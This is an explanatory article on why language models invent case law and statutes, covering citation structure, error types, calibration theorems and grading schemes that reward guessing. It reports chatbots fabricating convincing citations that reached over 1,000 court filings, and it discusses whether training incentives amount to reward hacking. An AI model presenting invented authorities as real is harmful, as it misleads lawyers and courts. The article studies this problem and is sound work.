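# Why language models invent case law and statutes, and how often legal research tools do it

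## What is an invented legal authority?

An invented legal authority is a court decision, statute or rule of procedure that someone cites in a legal argument but that does not exist. Lawyers call any source of law they may cite to a court an "authority". *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes fabricated authorities as rare in court filings until people began drafting legal documents with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs can produce party names, a volume number, a page and a year for a case that no court ever heard. The paper counts over 1,000 court filings that contain such citations.

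Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a falsehood that a model presents as fact. A legal hallucination is a false statement of law, or a false claim that a source supports a statement. The term covers invented cases, but also real decisions that a model cites for something the judges never wrote.

### Why courts need real authorities

In England, the United States and other common-law countries, judges decide cases partly by following earlier decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes precedent as following an earlier decision because the two cases are the same, meaning the same in the respects that matter. Someone seeking a favourable ruling therefore has to point the judge to the earlier decision, and the judge has to be able to read it.

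*Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, a 1993 asbestos case, is an ordinary example. A federal appeals court in New York had to decide whether a trial judge was right to try 48 claims together. Circuit Judge McLaughlin went through a list of factors, such as whether the workers had shared a worksite and whether they had the same disease. The list came from the same court's 1990 decision in *Johnson v. Celotex*, which had quoted a 1983 Maryland decision. Some twenty years after *Malcolm*, New York courts were still citing McLaughlin's opinion for the list.

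Each judge in that chain could open the earlier opinion, see why the court had used the list, and disagree. An invented case has no real opinion to open, so the other side and the judge's staff lose hours looking for one. If nobody looks, the court may base a ruling on law that no court or legislature made. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case: "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

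In a real opinion, only the holding, the legal point that the court decided, counts as law that later courts may have to follow. *Holding v. Dictum*, a teaching page by DocMcKee, explains that a holding binds lower courts in the same jurisdiction. Other remarks in the opinion, called dicta, may persuade a later judge but do not bind one. So a lawyer who presents dicta as a holding overstates their weight, even if the case and the quotation are real.

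A real case can also stop being good law. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the rule allowing the President to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause violates the separation of powers. The trial court had relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision that upheld the same protection. The justices considered the quality of that decision's reasoning, its consistency with other cases, how workable its rule was and how far people had come to rely on it, then overruled what remained of it by a vote of six to three (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The citation to *Humphrey's Executor* still leads to the published opinion, but a lawyer who cites it today for the Commission's independence is citing overruled law, and a reader could not learn this from the 1935 text.

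### The parts of a citation

A case citation shows where a decision is published. American courts publish many of their decisions in reporters, which Dingledy's *How to Find a Case with the Citation* defines as series of books that collect decisions in chronological order. His example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), a 1954 decision that begins at page 483 of volume 347 of the United States Reports. The citation does not name the court because writers leave it out for Supreme Court cases, as Salisbury University's guide notes.

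Citations to lower courts have more parts. Liu and colleagues take apart *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993):

| Part | In this citation | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | Aves v. Shah | The parties |
| Volume | 997 | The book in the series |
| Reporter | F.2d | The Federal Reporter, second series, which covers the federal appeals courts |
| First page | 762 | Where the decision begins |
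| Pincite | 767 | The exact page that supports the writer's point |
| Court | 10th Cir. | The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit |
| Year | 1993 | When the court decided the case |

The volume, reporter and first page make up the reporter citation, which is enough by itself to find the case. The other parts are partly redundant, which helps anyone checking the citation. The case name has to match the page, and the year has to match the volume because the volumes run in chronological order.

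Several reporters may print the same decision, so one Supreme Court case can have three correct citations with different numbers. Many decisions are never printed in a reporter, and lawyers cite these by a number in a commercial database. For instance, "2019 WL 1396975" refers to a 2019 document in Westlaw, a subscription service.

Statute citations are shorter. For example, 42 U.S.C. § 1983 is the law under which people sue state officials for violating their federal rights. "U.S.C." stands for the United States Code. The number 42 is the title and 1983 is the section, according to Loyola University New Orleans College of Law's *Find It*. The Code arranges the general and permanent federal laws by subject into 54 titles, and its basic unit is the section, according to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Detailed Guide to the United States Code Content and Features*.

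The section numbers of statutes can change. Section 140 of title 10 of the U.S. Code was originally section 137, and was section 139 for some years. A provision can also have two numbers at once, as section 401 of the Social Security Act is also section 601 of title 42. A statute citation that seems wrong may therefore be out of date or follow the numbering of the original act. A wrong digit often leads to another real provision, and because a statute citation has no party names to compare with the number, the reader has to look at the text to notice the error.

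### A real page with the wrong case on it

Liu and colleagues asked a series of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and checked the citations. They use the citation "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)" to explain their method.

The citation's form is correct. "In re" means "in the matter of", and courts do decide disputes over grand jury subpoenas, which are orders to give evidence in a criminal investigation. Volume 995 of the Federal Reporter's second series exists and has a page 348. But the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*, the asbestos decision, which concerns a civil award to a sheet-metal worker's estate and does not involve a grand jury.

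The starting page is also wrong. Online copies of opinions mark the printed book's page breaks. In McLaughlin's opinion, the marker for page 348 comes after the opening paragraph, just before the background section. New York courts cite *Malcolm* as starting on page 346, and its text fills all of page 348, so no case begins there.

The citation gives the correct court and year for that page, since *Malcolm* is a 1993 Second Circuit decision. Someone who checked only that volume 995 contains Second Circuit cases from 1993 would find nothing wrong. Searching by name might not help much either, because courts have used the generic title "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" for many disputes. To find the error, a reader has to compare the name in the citation with the case on that page.

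### Five kinds of wrong citation

The grand jury example is what Liu and colleagues call a case name mismatch, one of five kinds of error in a scheme they drew from real court filings. In a mismatch, the name and the number belong to different cases, or no case by that name appears under that number. A lawyer in Pennsylvania made the same mistake by citing "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc." as a Pennsylvania court's decision, numbered 2019 WL 1396975. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a decision of a federal court in New York.

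A non-existent citation refers to a legal authority that does not exist. In a Nevada case, for example, a litigant without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which is not a real case.

The other three errors involve the contents of a real case. A wrong pincite gives a page that does not contain the quotation or support the point, as when a brief cites page 511 for something on page 514. Exact page numbers matter because opinions can run to dozens of pages, and one Ohio court warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations without them. A misquotation puts quotation marks around words that are not in the opinion. One litigant quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, as recognising courts' "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct", but that phrase does not appear in the opinion.

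Misrepresenting what an authority says is the error most likely to change the outcome of a case. A lawyer in a Pennsylvania defamation suit wrote that the court in *Blackwell v. Eskin* had required plaintiffs to show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The citation leads to a real case, but the opinion does not discuss that question.

Some kinds of error take more work to catch than others. To test how well software could catch them, Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs, added some false case summaries written by language models, and gave several models search tools to find the mistakes. The last column of the table shows how many of these mistakes GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) found.

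| Kind of error | What exposes it | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Looking the citation up in a database | 100% |
| Case name mismatch | Looking it up and comparing the names | 100% |
| Wrong pincite | Reading the cited page, in a copy with page numbers | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | Searching the opinion for the exact words | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented content | Reading and understanding the opinion | 83.2% |

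The two perfect scores probably overstate the software's ability, because the researchers made non-existent citations by using reporters that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". A made-up page in a genuine reporter would be harder to spot. GPT-5 also raised more false alarms than correct ones. The score for pincites was low because, for many cases, only the paid services Westlaw and LexisNexis supply the page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

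A lookup can also fail to find a real case. CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project, lacked 2,854 of the 27,949 distinct citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from federal appeal briefs of 2012 to 2021. The missing citations, about one in ten, were mostly Westlaw and Lexis numbers. The briefs predate ChatGPT, so there is little reason to suspect that these cases were invented. A failed lookup is a reason to search elsewhere, but it doesn't prove on its own that a case is invented. A false citation also doesn't prove that a machine wrote it. One of the briefs gave 587 U.S. 460 instead of 567 U.S. 460 because of a typing error.

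An overruled case falls outside the five kinds because its citation can be correct in every part. Hicks lists it separately. Catching one requires a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated each decision. For now, citators generally require a paid subscription.

### How a language model produces a citation

A language model writes by predicting the next token, which can be a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens or more, and the model calculates the probability of each one coming next, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A long legal brief takes many thousands of these steps.

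The probabilities come from training. A developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous collection of text and adjusts its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve the predictions. Further training then turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions. The finished model consists of these weights. They may be enough to reproduce passages that occurred often in the training text, but the model cannot look up a page in them.

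Suppose a language model is continuing text that ends with "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d". In legal writing a page number nearly always comes next, so the most likely tokens are digits, and the model may well produce 348. It does not look in volume 995. The model uses the same procedure whether the citation turns out to be real or invented. It also produces 483 after "Brown v. Board of Education, 347 U.S.", which is correct because that sequence is common in the training text.

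Answering from the weights alone is called closed-book. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program instead uses the user's question to search a collection of documents, such as court opinions, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. The model can then draw on the opinion's name, page numbers and wording as it writes. In newer systems, the model can also request searches itself, read the results and search again. GPT-5 worked this way in the citation test, and Free Law Project offers a connector that lets several popular AI assistants search CourtListener in the same way, so that they look up cases "instead of guessing", in Hicks's words.

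Searching adds text to the model's input, but the model still writes its answer token by token. When the input includes the right opinion, the correct case name and page number become by far the most likely continuation, though the model can still miscopy them or misdescribe the holding. Many chatbots may search for one question and answer the next from their weights. The two answers can look the same on the screen, so a user who wants to know where a citation came from has to check whether the chatbot ran a search for that answer.

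## Why does a model write a convincing citation to a case that does not exist?

A language model's training data contains a huge number of legal citations, but the page number of a minor case may appear only once or twice. The model therefore learns the format of a citation almost perfectly but learns such page numbers badly. When it writes a citation from its weights, each part can be a likely continuation of the text before it, even though no case with that name appears on that page.

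### Building the citation part by part

Some parts of the false citation from Liu and colleagues, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)", are much easier for a model to learn than others, although nobody recorded what the model computed while writing it.

The name is easy to predict because it is a common title in disputes of this kind. "F.2d" is easy too, because it follows the names of thousands of federal appeals cases. The pincite only has to fall a few pages after the first page. The model can predict the year without knowing the case, since it can learn from any citation to volume 995 that the volume dates from about 1993. The court is harder because one volume prints decisions from many federal appeals courts. "2d Cir." is right for that page, either by luck or because the model retained something about *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*, the case actually printed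 there.

The model must still supply the volume and first page, which it can't infer from any pattern. Suppose it has narrowed the choice to 50 volumes of 1,000 pages each, and five real cases with the title it has written begin in them. A random pick among the 50,000 pages would find one of the five once in 10,000 tries on average, and the other 9,999 citations would look just as convincing.

Models learn part of the link between a citation and its case. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave ten models only a case's citation and asked them to pick its holding from five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was right on 34.7% of 406 items, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 74.4%. Picking a holding is much easier than writing a volume and page number from memory, because the right answer is among the options and the citation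 gives hints, such as the court and the year.

The best evidence on which parts of a citation a model remembers comes from academic references. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had no access to search, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics, and checked the 100 references by hand. Only 15 were completely correct; 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

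Niimi then compared those 68 with the number of times other authors had cited each paper, as a rough measure of how often it appeared in the model's training data. Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate from fairly low citation counts upward. Co-authors and journal names were nearly always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even above that. Among the papers whose details the model reproduced almost perfectly, the least cited had 1,248 citations.

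The publication year showed no relation to citation counts. Niimi suggests the model guesses a year from the topic. A simpler explanation may be the prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year. All four mistaken references in Niimi's error analysis give 2023.

Some of the false references consisted largely of real parts. Asked for papers on a marketing method called RFM analysis, GPT-4.1 produced a nonexistent paper titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Two of the authors' names came from one real paper, the start of the title came from another, and the journal was real. Heavy exposure to a paper in training did not always prevent such mixing. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, both famous, and the model merged them into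 a nonexistent review article. Case titles recur far more often than paper titles, so such confusion may well be worse in law, but Niimi did not test legal citations.

### Why the summary fits the invented case

After writing a citation, the model is likely to describe the case, because a description usually comes next in legal writing. Courts often put one in parentheses right after the citation, beginning with "holding that". The model generates a likely description from the case name, the court, the year and the argument of the brief. After "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas", it might write that a court may quash a subpoena if compliance would be unreasonable. Real opinions contain many sentences like this, and the rule may be good law.

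Nothing in the model's input marks the case as invented. Lawyers hardly ever cite a case and then say that it does not exist, so the model is very unlikely to do so. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". The prompt has no truthful ending, and a retraction is unlikely because the training text contains so few of them. An invented citation has the same effect as this prompt, although the model wrote the citation itself.

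Some researchers blame the habit of writing one token at a time. Kalai and Vempala only partly agree. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(t₁ … tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

So a model that predicted whole documents perfectly would also predict single tokens perfectly, and it would avoid a volume number that could not lead to a true citation. Kalai and Vempala concede that real networks may not have enough computing power to look ahead like this. Writing token by token explains how one wrong number leads to a paragraph about a case that never happened, but not why the model lacked the right number.

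### Facts that appear once in the training text

Kalai and Vempala asked how much a model would have to invent even if its training text contained no errors. Their answer applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. Where a case is published is one such fact, since a reader can't tell from the name *Malcolm v. National Gypsum* that the case begins on page 346.

Their argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. In their sense, a language model is calibrated if the statements it gives a certain probability appear about that often, on average, in real text. Training on next-token prediction pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards accurate probabilities.

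The first step is to estimate how often new text will contain a fact that the training text lacks. The Good-Turing estimate does this by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once by the number of training examples. If one example is removed, its fact is missing from the rest only if it appeared once. The share of examples whose fact appears only once therefore indicates how often the next example will contain a new fact.

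A calibrated model has to give unseen facts about as much total probability as they have in real text. But it cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala's simplest version of the result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

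Here, n is the number of training documents. The theorem assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, that each states at most one fact, and that every stated fact is true. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and that the model writes without a prompt.

Imagine a corpus that mentions 1,000 cases, with one citation in each document:

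| Number of cases | Documents citing each case | Documents in total |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 600 |
| 300 | 4 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 42 | 4,200 |
| 1,000 | | 6,000 |

Although 60% of the cases appear only once, the formula divides by the number of documents, so the once-seen share is 600 out of 6,000, or 10%. If there are 500,000 plausible false citations for every true one, the third term subtracts only 0.06 percentage points from that share, but the last term subtracts 9.0. For a perfectly calibrated model, the theorem therefore guarantees a hallucination rate of only about 0.9%. In a corpus 10,000 times as large with the same proportions, the last term shrinks to 0.09 points and the guaranteed minimum rises to about 9.8%.

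The once-seen share estimates how much real legal text is about cases absent from the corpus, which are where a calibrated model invents. It does not imply that the model gets the 600 once-seen cases wrong, since the model could memorise all of them.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With 60 million training examples and the same 10% share, its formula gives a minimum error rate of 8.2% for a calibrated model. The paper also proved that some calibrated model can reach about 10.2%, so the minimum is close to the best achievable rate. Both figures assume that users ask about cases in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, so lawyers who ask mostly about obscure cases should expect higher error rates.

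### Telling a true citation from a false one

Kalai and colleagues also proved a more general result that isn't limited to errors about arbitrary facts. It compares writing true statements with a task that seems easier, deciding whether a given statement is valid.

They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are false ones, drawn evenly at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible false statements, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is:

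error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the test − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability of those statements in the training distribution.

As a simpler example, suppose the training text cites 1,000 cases equally often, and each case has one true location and 99 plausible false ones. That makes 1,000 valid statements and 99,000 false ones. The model has learned the locations of 900 cases. For each of the other 100, it is equally likely to give any of the 100 candidate locations.

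Each of those guesses has a probability of 1 in 100,000, which is below the threshold of 1 in 99,000. The model therefore rejects every statement about the 100 unlearned cases, including the 100 true ones. True statements make up half the test, and the model gets a tenth of them wrong, so its test error rate is 5%. Since δ is zero, the theorem gives a minimum writing error of 10% minus about 1%, or 9.0%. The actual rate is 9.9%, because a tenth of the model's citations are to the unlearned cases and 99 in 100 of those are wrong.

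The proof deals with the two kinds of test error separately. When the model accepts a false statement, it writes that statement at least twice as often as the statement comes up in the test. When it rejects true statements, the proof relies on calibration, which requires the model to produce low-probability statements about as often as real text contains them. There are too few true ones to fill that share of its output, so the rest must be false.

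A model can fail the test because there is no pattern to learn, as with the unlearned locations above, or because it handles available information badly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

The argument about facts seen only once in training may explain less of the problem with case law than it seems to. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear many times online, in reference lists, indexes and their authors' CVs, and conclude that invented references are not statistically inevitable. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that the cause may be that the network stores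 titles less reliably than a database does.

Niimi's results fit this explanation. A paper with several hundred citations has probably appeared in the training text many times, yet GPT-4.1 still got details wrong. Published appeals decisions probably appear many times too, since several websites carry them and later courts cite them. The once-seen argument should apply more to minor trial-court orders that nobody cited again. None of these papers measures what share of case law appears only once in the training text, so how much of the problem this accounts for is unknown.

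### Are invented cases inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean that hallucination is inevitable. It applies to calibrated models, and developers do not have to keep a model calibrated after the first stage of training. OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers, and less well calibrated afterwards.

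In the example with 900 learned cases, the model can avoid writing false citations by writing "I don't know" whenever it comes to one of the other 100. It still fails to recognise 100 true citations in the test. The model now gives a tenth of its probability to a sentence that never appears in the training text, which raises δ to 10%. The theorem therefore still holds, but its guaranteed minimum falls below zero and no longer implies that the model must write any false citations.

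Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough by itself to stop a model from inventing citations. A calibrated model would write "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in the text, which need not match how often the model lacks the answer.

Looking up citations is another way to avoid inventing them. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know." A legal version could search a complete list of published decisions and refuse to cite anything not on it. It could still describe a real decision wrongly, and if developers have graded the model only on correct answers, they have still rewarded it for guessing when a search finds nothing.

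Other authors have argued on different grounds that hallucination is inevitable. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a proof that no computable model can match every computable set of right answers on all questions. Such proofs typically use a diagonal argument, in which one numbers all possible models and defines the right answers to differ from the first model's answer to question one, the second model's answer to question two, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

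This proof has little bearing on legal citations. It constructs at least one question that a model gets wrong, but it doesn't show that anyone would ask that question or how many others there are. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes the same argument and warns that results from diagonal arguments need careful discussion before anyone draws practical conclusions. Published cases also form a finite list, so it is possible to look up whether a case begins on page 348 of volume 995. A model that declines to answer also fails to match the right answer, but it asserts nothing false.

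*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) instead places the obstacle in the step where a model combines what it has learned into one answer. It claims that for some questions this step cannot have all the properties users want at once. Kalai and colleagues cite a related trade-off from other theoretical work, in which a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The second option seems acceptable for legal research. A tool that leaves out some real cases is less useful, but a lawyer can search further, whereas an invented case may end up in a filing.

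### Invented academic references

Language models also invent scholarly references, and researchers have measured this on a larger scale than invented cases. In an early test of 636 references, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 were completely fabricated, compared with 18% of those from GPT-4. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, March 2026) audited ten models and 69,557 references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser's software looked for each reference in three scholarly databases and scored the match by title, authors and year.

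The share of references without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5 (48.8%), while GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-4o-mini (45.3%). Naser offers several possible reasons for Haiku's decline, including changes in its training data, but could not test them. ChatGPT's legal citations have not improved steadily either. Liu and colleagues found a higher rate of false ones from GPT-5.1 than from an August 2024 release of GPT-4o.

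These percentages depend heavily on how close a match has to be:

| Model | No match, strict rule | No match, looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Under the looser rule, the range for all ten models is 9.3% to 23.8%, and the gap between the two Haiku models falls from 8.0 points to 3.6. The looser rule probably gives a better estimate of how many papers were invented. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the references that only the looser rule accepts, and 71 were real. Only 6% of the references that failed the strict rule, or about 2.5% of the whole set, resembled no indexed publication. Most of the rest were distorted versions of real references, much like the partly correct ones in Niimi's experiment. The audit also did not score volume and page numbers,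 so a reference could pass with the wrong page, a mistake that in a legal citation would lead to a different case.

In another respect, the headline rates may be too low. Requests for recent papers produced 74.1% unconfirmed references and requests for classic papers 55.0%, both well above the 41.7% for the whole set. The overall rate is probably lower because some prompts gave the model a list of papers to choose from, so it did not have to remember any.

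The differences between subjects and periods fit the account of memory above. Every model did worse on recent papers, which had less time to accumulate mentions before training ended. AI research, which is plentiful online, had a rate of 26.6%, compared with 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser also ran the prompts three times. Of the references that a model gave in only one run, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those it repeated in at least two runs. We would expect this if the model reproduces well-known references from memory and guesses the missing parts of others afresh each time.

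Naser's claim that models invent references only because users ask for them has much weaker support. None of the 3,030 answers in the comparison condition contained a formal citation, but the models in that condition were instructed not to cite specific papers. The result shows that they followed this instruction and leaves open what they would do if nobody mentioned citations.

The audit did not cover law, the largest models or models specialised in reasoning, and it tested models without search. Its rates therefore do not apply to case citations or to the best systems of late 2026. GPT-5-mini, which had the lowest rate, also gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini for the same prompts (3,555 against 7,824), and this pattern may hold for those citations and systems too. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained the newer model to give a reference only when its confidence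 is high.

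## Why does it answer instead of saying it knows no such case?

A model that has no reliable memory of a case could reply that it knows of no such case. How often it does depends on how developers grade answers, how the question is worded and, in the few models researchers have examined internally, whether a name in the question is familiar.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most benchmark tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing is always the best strategy under this rule. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Even a random page number with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right therefore has a better expected score than "I don't know".

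Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions about case law. Each knows 60 of the answers and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. One always guesses, and the other replies "I don't know" 40 times:

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score under usual grading | Score if each error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

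Under the usual grading, the model with 36 false answers scores best. Kalai and colleagues report a similar result in *Nature* for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong, but its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

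Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer containing falsehoods. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this leads them to select models that guess. On this account, a model has gaps after its first stage of training because of the statistical bound, and later training does not teach it to admit them because the grading favors guessing.

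The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but nobody has measured how much of the problem it causes. Kalai and colleagues did not train two otherwise identical models under different grading rules. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly criticizes their analysis for naming both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer, because the model knows about equally little in both cases but an honest answer would be different.

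### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence required before answering. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (Their 2025 paper prints 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) A model that answers then earns on average:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

The average score for answering is above zero only if p is above 0.75. An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. Each 10% guess in the table loses an average of 2.6 points, so 40 of them lower a score of 60 to −44. A law firm would probably want much more than 75% confidence before putting a citation in a brief. At t = 0.99, an error loses 99 points.

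Several school and university entrance exams have already used penalties for wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so that the same model can guess in a quiz and abstain where errors do more harm. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated penalty of one point, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models showed the same pattern. Accuracy scores can therefore discourage a developer from adopting a safeguard that reduces errors.

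All four models in the experiment abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but without the safeguard they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that scores collapsed in the same way on hard science questions, because models kept answering as the penalty grew. Also instructing them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty did not help.

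Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether small open models follow the stated threshold, t. At t = 0.75, the twelve model versions, with 3 to 8 billion weights, abstained on an average of 20% of general-knowledge questions. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Even when Moon told the models the probability that an answer was right, the threshold had almost no effect on whether they gave it.

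The models responded to the option to abstain and hardly at all to the consequences of an error. They also withheld many correct answers. With the extra line, they answered fewer than a tenth of the questions, although they got 35% to 61% of a larger set right when told never to abstain. A lawyer who adds "say so if you don't know" to a request may therefore lose some real cases along with the invented ones, though Moon did not test legal questions.

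Wording has a large effect in bigger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B received a prompt that worked for GPT-4o, but it abstained on under 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, the model abstained on more than 80% of questions when complete confidence was required.

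Training might work better than instructions. Moon trained one open model, OLMo 3 7B, on examples of when to answer at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not seen in training. Training on four thresholds corrected this, so the model answered more often at lower thresholds. But putting "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question still made it answer about 93% of the time at t = 0.75, where it had been abstaining on nearly everything. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses the penalty as the training reward and aims for one model that follows any stated threshold. It describes earlier failures, which researchers had attributed to noisy training across many thresholds or to the limited capacity of a single model.

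Kalai and colleagues concede that, in practice, users rarely state a confidence threshold. A person who asks a chatbot for a case on wrongful dismissal doesn't mention penalties for wrong answers, so the model has to infer that a false citation would be harmful.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the whole argument. It holds that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining because it only computes the next token, so rewards can change the style of its output but cannot stop it from making things up.

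A language model can also generate "I don't know," and training can make that reply more likely. Models differ too much in how often they invent answers for invention to be a fixed property of generating text. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names and allowed "NA" as a reply. The share of names that a model classified as if they were real ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. Still, no reward in training can supply a page number that the model never learned.

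### Familiar names

Researchers have also looked inside a few models for the mechanism behind a refusal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable approximation of it from "features", which are patterns of internal activity that often match a recognisable concept. They traced which features strengthened or weakened others, then altered those features in the original model to see whether its answers changed.

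When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant switch that group on, so the model refuses by default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features linked to known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". Boosting those features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport.

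The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model declined to name a paper.

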